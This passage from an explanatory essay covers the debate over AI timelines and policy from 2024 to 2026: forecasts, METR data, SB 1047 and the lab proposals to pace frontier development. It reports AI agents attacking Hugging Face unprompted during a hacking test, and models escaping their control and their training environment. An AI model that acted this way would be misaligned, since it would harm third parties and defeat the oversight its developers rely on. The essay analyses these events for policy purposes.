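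They are most critical of nonproliferation, their term for limits on who may have powerful models. Such limits concentrate power in a few companies, which is one of the harms they fear most. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, adds that nuclear controls could at least focus on enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps control what researchers publish. The American government tried to restrict encryption in a similar way in the 1990s but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

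In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer policies that make society harder to damage. Governments could pay people to find security flaws, help hospitals and schools use AI to test their systems, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse, because attackers can use AI without first reorganising a workplace. Their case against strict limits depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. People could accept or reject that case whether they expect AGI in three years or fifty. It is weaker if dangerous abilities spread within months, because hospitals and power companies would have only those months to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think the American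 government is bad at organising this kind of work.

### The premises in dispute

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would change their minds. Much of their disagreement depended on whether skills that AI learns in simulations carry over to real work. Cotra could imagine a model that practises on millions of video games and then needs only 10,000 examples, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer. Narayanan thought that much of the learning had to happen inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. He agreed he would have to reconsider if a company developed a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in the laboratory. A reliable shopping agent would also impress him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

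They also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products, so the public would see few effects until a very capable system arrived. Narayanan expected gradual effects outside the companies whatever happened inside them. He said that people who want costly precautions should name an observable sign that would show the danger growing. Otherwise, he said, their argument has the same structure as a demand to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow.

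Cotra then asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could see inside the companies and found AI systems leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be strong evidence against much of his position. Both wanted rules requiring companies to disclose such uses of AI.

When Cotra described a trial in which an AI talks high-school students through making smallpox, Narayanan said he would rather tighten controls on the materials, and he called a pause one of the least effective responses. But he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence of danger were compelling and attackers could not simply switch to an open model. He did not mention AGI in setting these conditions.

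AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the summer of 2025, names recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a gradually larger part in AI research. Kokotajlo's group also expects gradual change, but thinks the curve will be extremely steep. Neither side had a measurement that settled how fast the change would be.

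The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis program, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institution. That figure includes anyone who had used it at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that occasional use changes little. The objection is stronger for AI laboratories, where AI would begin to improve itself. They face few regulations, know their own tools well and can use a new model immediately, so most of the usual causes of slow adoption do not apply to them.

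The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI must always need two decades of road tests, since teenagers can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. A commenter on the reply doubts the comparison because people may bring skills of movement and balance that took evolution a very long time to produce. The example shows that learning to drive need not take millions of hours on real roads, though not that current AI methods are close to learning with so much less practice.

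The two sides also reason differently about uncertain dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a speculative risk. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, and that some people in early 2020 dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative. It would want preparation even if superintelligence were 50 or 100 years away, because the next generations would then face the problem.

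This last point means that the expected date of AGI explains only part of the disagreement. Expecting AGI sooner adds to the urgency that members of the AI Futures Project feel, but they would still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor if they expected it later. The two groups agree on many measures, including transparency, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies".

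### What happened in 2026

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions about what AI would be like and how people would use it were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and its automated coder of March 2027 would become 35, moving the automated coder to March 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's April 2026 median of mid-2028. But the grade covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI speeds up research much, so it is little evidence of how fast progress would be after that.

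The scenario also relied on METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *AI 2027* assumed that this length was doubling every four months and that the growth might speed up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. However, METR corrected some recent values downward in March, and other estimates are still about four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, completed one-hour tasks half the time. About a year later, a preview of Claude Mythos managed tasks of at least 16 hours, the longest that METR's tests can reliably measure.

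This is fast, but the scenario requires faster progress. In it, AI can complete tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. In the spring of 2026, Mythos could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours at that level of reliability. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, by March 2027 would take more than nine doublings, or one every five or six weeks. At one doubling every four months, the figure in March 2027 would be about 25 hours. However, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were unsure how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, so the scenario's date for the coder could be roughly right even if its task length is wrong.

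AI 2027's financial forecasts have been fairly accurate. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain earns $35 billion in revenue in 2026. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. The American military also expands its contracts with OpenBrain in the scenario, in late 2026. The Defense Department had already signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025.

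The spread of AI through business fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to use AI, and a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The extra code had to pass through later steps that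 AI did not speed up as much, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Neither set of results refutes the other side. METR measures well-defined software tasks, and Narayanan had argued that such tests show progress in methods but are little guide to practical use. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on what happens inside the laboratories, so slow adoption by ordinary firms hardly affects it. The evidence that Cotra and Narayanan agreed on would be a better test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. This is some of the evidence Narayanan asked for, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

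Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a poor test, since people often do it willingly. The result does not quite contradict their prediction, but it weakens their more general claim that human persuasion is already near its limit.

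### A short timeline as a reason to race

Ten months before the scenario appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a similar forecast but drew a different policy from it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. A few more years at that rate would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

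Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach AGI first. He thought laboratories should protect their secrets from China, and he expected the government to take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028. He also cared about safety, and argued that a country with a lead of two years, rather than two months, would have time to spend some months on alignment at the critical moment.

In *AI 2027* the theft of a model destroys exactly this kind of lead. Kokotajlo's group therefore put its hopes in a deal that both countries can check, while Aschenbrenner put his in better security and a larger lead. Their dates were almost the same. They disagreed about whether America can stay ahead and whether China would keep an agreement, and no forecast about AI capabilities answers either question. (Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm that bets on AI, so he also gained a financial interest in rapid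 growth.)

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view that AI is just another tool but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so powerful, America must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

### AGI, superintelligence or neither

Other researchers wanted the field to stop treating AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul, Leif Hancox-Li, Margaret Mitchell and others list six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is treating the choice of goal as purely technical, when it also depends on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to name specific goals, pursue several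 at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

The illusion of consensus is a real problem for policy, as the OpenAI–Microsoft contract showed. But the proposal was addressed mainly to researchers and has little influence over companies that have already chosen their goal. Like the similar advice from Gebru and Torres, it does not depend on when AGI might arrive, and a scientist could follow it and still oppose a pause.

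By then several companies were aiming for superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and in November Microsoft formed a team to pursue what it called humanist superintelligence. The term "superintelligence" made the ambition clearer, because "AGI" had come to mean anything from a good office assistant to a machine that outperforms all of humanity.

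It also gave opponents something more specific to oppose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter. Other signatories included the Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

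The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The new statement called for a ban that would last until certain conditions were met, so it could appeal both to people who expected superintelligence in 2028 and to people who expected it in 2060. It also did not cover today's products or more specialised research. But the signatories did not explain how anyone would detect a forbidden project, or how much consensus would be enough to lift the ban.

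MIRI published a much more detailed proposal the next month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used.

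A limit on computing power alone would not stay effective. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit could match GPT-4 in less than three years. The draft therefore also restricts research. Narayanan and Kapoor would find this part hardest to accept, since governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both think self-improvement is the central danger, but they disagree about how much a slowdown can achieve. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a staff member's review, praises the scenario's attention to self-improvement but calls the race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Someone who believes this will want a halt until the safety problem is solved, rather than a slower approach to superintelligence.

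### One bill in California

These groups had already taken sides on a much milder measure, which would not have required anyone to pause. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

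The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Musk backed it although his company, xAI, would have had to comply. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and several Californian members of Congress. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener dropped plans for a new agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

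People's positions on the bill were poorly predicted by when they expected AGI. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both expected it within a few years, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic gave it cautious support. Many OpenAI employees disagreed with their company. Academics' positions more closely matched their beliefs about how dangerous AI was, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun and Ng on the other, as in 2023.

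The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom still said that California should not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting. His reasons are close to the view, common among university critics, that governments should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. They apply less well to dangers that arise inside a laboratory before anyone uses the model, which is what worries the AI Futures Project.

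Narayanan and Kapoor say that sceptics about catastrophic risk became an organised camp in 2024, especially during this debate. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan cited an essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht on how the bill had united companies protecting their interests with scholars who objected on principle. Narayanan reasoned that if a weak bill could do this, stronger measures would provoke proportionally stronger opposition.

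A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor had both asked for such measures.

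## Laboratories ask for a slower pace, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. Nine months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to limit how fast any leading company could develop AI, and OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit the same day. Both companies wanted slower progress under rules that would also bind their rivals. Neither proposed a general pause, and neither company's head had signed the 2023 pause letter.

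### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic had made the promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 replaced it with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog Tech Trenches, often a harsh critic of the company, concedes in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that his logic is sound.

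Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, argued for the change. He thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter, gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make later agreements between laboratories and governments harder to reach. Anthropic was proposing such agreements by the autumn.

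The old policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. But it did not produce agreement on how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology, so a binary trigger was hard to apply.

Anthropic loosened its rule while its chief executive, Amodei, thought AGI might be very close. He had said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so a later forecast does not explain the withdrawal. A short timeline makes safeguards more urgent, but it also makes a company more afraid of falling behind for a few months.

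In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter all developers from deploying models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The company also offered to slow down if all its rivals did. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would always refuse.

### What the employees asked for

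Employees went further in July, when 1,134 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their main request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for governments to support international cooperation on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

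*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes signatories explaining how pacing differs from pausing. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the present one. Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket to the car unless the driver can turn the rocket off.

No large survey of laboratory staff exists, so the letter is some of the best evidence of what they think, although its signers are not a random sample. They made a shared request without giving a shared forecast of harm. One signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, a number he said would change from day to day. Another signer, Ball, thought that things would probably go extraordinarily well if people took even moderate care.

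According to thezvi, sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will progress. Ball and Thomas partly fit this pattern, since both took very rapid progress seriously and both supported the letter. They disagreed widely about the danger, but agreeing about speed was enough for both to support a request to prepare. It would probably not be enough for them to agree on how long to slow down, because Thomas also wanted time for a long list of work, including better methods for seeing inside models, outside audits and stronger defences against biological weapons.

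### The summer's incidents and OpenAI's pauses

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had told them to. After reviewing their own tests, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped their control. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic at first told Congress its incidents were best understood as the result of badly configured tests, not evidence that its models had bad goals, but later withdrew that explanation.

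OpenAI slowed down twice after these events. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI later said that the second pause came at "a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

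These were real halts by one company acting alone, which Kaplan had said in February made little sense, but they were short. A company can stop for two weeks to repair its security without losing much of its lead, whereas the promise Anthropic had withdrawn could have stopped it for as long as the safety problem lasted.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. He gave two new reasons. First, AI was helping to build its successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and this seemed to be speeding up progress. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. He thought a more capable group with similar faults could, within six to 12 months, take over computers on a large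 scale and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature. The blogger Brittney Ball reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that he argued the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying their dangers to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, and called today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. By this argument, a month of delay becomes more valuable as models become more capable, because researchers have better subjects to study.

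He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
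- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while they keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

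Amodei hoped that slowing down would add "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. This would take a large slowdown, and a larger one the later companies begin. If a level is T years away at the present pace and companies slow to a fraction f of that pace, they gain T × (1/f − 1) years. At half speed, they gain two years if the level is two years away. If it is six months away, as Amodei feared for destructive groups of agents, half speed gains only six months, and gaining a full year means cutting the pace to a third.

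### Progress at twice the old pace

Better evidence on the pace came on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks from mid-August examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish).

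The estimate rests mainly on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but considered that share very uncertain.

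METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included models the company had not released. People who see only public models will therefore tend to underestimate how fast the leading companies are progressing, which supports the laboratory leaders' claim to know more than outsiders. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that even METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

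In the scenario *AI 2027*, overall progress reaches about twice its normal speed in January 2027. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic reached that pace in October 2026, about three months earlier. If the true figure is 1.3 times normal speed, the company would be well behind the scenario's schedule, and if it is 3 times, more than five months ahead. The comparison is loose because METR measured the change from a period when programmers already had some help from AI.

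There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

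Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to verify. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The risk of helping other companies go faster is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI development by showing that it is accelerating. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

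Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". This was her personal interpretation. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would watch the companies from inside. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

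Under the speed limit, the most specific part, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it is used to build the next, and the cycle could not keep getting shorter.

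A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow a runaway process much more than it would slow present development. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds a year in which each model helps to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. In July the policy analyst Samuel Hammond had extended the recent trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a schedule made sense. The wait would prevent releases at that pace. But companies could keep using older models for research during the wait, which is at most a third of the nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's example.

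Anthropic had already begun a milder version for itself, with a 14-day wait that would allow up to 26 rounds a year and an exemption for safety work. It had also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

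OpenAI's "People must remain in control of the future", by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, focuses on how capable AI should become. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

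To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the N pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

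Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". A developer can calculate it during training and does not need experts to write ever harder questions. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same unseen text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. Perplexity also may not reflect skills that a model gains in later training, when it practises long tasks. Hammond attributes most of the newest capabilities to this stage. A model subject to a limit based on perplexity alone could therefore become much better at acting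 on its own without any change in its score. OpenAI does not explain how to use a text-prediction score to compare a model with people.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
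|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that builds its own successors | AI too far beyond people for them to control |
| Proposed limit | A wait before a new model helps to build the next; no passing a threshold without matching safeguards | A cap on how far AI exceeds people; no passing a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| Measure | Days, with outside testing | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
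| Number | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Enforcer | A government agency | None |
| Already done | 14-day trial wait, pretraining delayed by at least six weeks, releases on hold | September pause, perplexity scores published |

OpenAI's proposed cap on capability could be much stricter than a waiting period, because a company that reaches the cap has to stop, while companies that repeatedly wait 90 days still make progress. But no one has set a number for the cap yet, so it does not restrict anyone.

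### Why neither company would stop

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first or people to lose its benefits, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He says the company would stop building it if it no longer believed this. OpenAI writes that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and that it is therefore "imperative" to continue building smarter systems. It also thinks competition gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating in one company. Altman and Brockman nevertheless say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over the future.

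The concern about authoritarian states is a reason not to pause unilaterally, and it would mostly not apply if China joined a pause that others could verify. In a review of the second essay, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause on that condition. If so, his case rests on the difficulty of reaching an agreement. Otherwise, it rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that Anthropic can build it safely and would notice if it could not. He gives little argument for that confidence.

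The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the assumption that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. He argues that the situation is dangerous enough for each laboratory to stop capabilities research at once, and that if one did, others would find it easier to follow. Amodei sees a similar effect with safety practices, writing that rival companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He would probably answer Irving that a company that stops has less influence, since he thinks the effect is strongest for a leading company. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

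### Meta and Google

Meta had promised in 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not make the model safe. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had already held back a model over safety and security concerns. His argument favours leaving the decision to each developer, which Anthropic and OpenAI say puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

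Google's position is less clear. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, and the Indian Express lists Google DeepMind among the supporters of Amodei's September call. Also in September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Google and Anthropic described much the same development, but only Anthropic delayed a model because of it. A company that wants a joint slowdown can consistently keep going until there is one, but outsiders cannot tell it from a company that does not want a slowdown at all.

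### A nearer date, or a more visible danger?

Amodei says new evidence changed his mind, but it is less clear that his expected date for AGI moved. He had thought for at least two years that powerful AI might arrive in 2026, and during that time he did not ask for a pause or a slower pace. In September he was reacting to signs that AI was speeding up AI research. Such a speedup affects how quickly one advance follows another, as well as when AGI will arrive.

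The same evidence weakens Altman's 2023 argument for an early start. He favoured a short timeline with a slow takeoff, and expected developers to slow down at critical moments. If AI makes research much faster, a slow takeoff is less likely unless somebody imposes one. His support for limits in 2026 is therefore consistent with what he wrote in 2023, although he may also have had other reasons. METR's report appeared eight weeks after both men's September statements, so it cannot have caused them. But Anthropic's leaders could see the underlying data earlier, and McCandlish says the company began the project because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

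The summer's incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than any forecast does. The company stopped soon after its agents misbehaved, and it used the time for security work. It would have had to fix those faults even if AGI were 30 years away. The incidents explain Anthropic's six-week delay less well, at least by the company's account. Amodei says the delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

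His argument depends on both kinds of evidence. An escaped agent that can do little damage is a reason to build better test environments, and faster research might be welcome if models reliably did what people asked. He wants the whole industry to slow down because he expects the next groups of agents to be far more capable, and to arrive before anyone has learned to prevent the behaviour seen in July.

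### What the companies stood to gain

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in a first share offering. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came within days of a product launch or a financing event, but accepts that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before the listing. It launched so many products that year that some warnings would have fallen close to a launch by chance.

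According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, disclosing that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model against theft. The company listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also means that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it in November as an example to the industry.

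Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The week before, they had fallen below the offering price of $83. But MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so some funds had to buy the stock. Investors could also already read about the delay in October. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the essay made Anthropic more valuable, though it suggests that investors did not consider a six-week delay very costly.

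Outsiders cannot easily confirm how long Anthropic's delay lasts, because the company chose the original date, will choose the new one, and decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic also decides which research is exempt as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. But according to thezvi, the evaluators now inside the laboratories lack some of the access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and gives this as a reason for passing a law.

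A law could also favour the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let the established laboratories "close the club behind them". Testing and evaluators would indeed be harder for a small company trying to reach the frontier to manage than for one that has just raised $81 billion. The waiting period, however, would help weaker competitors catch up, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

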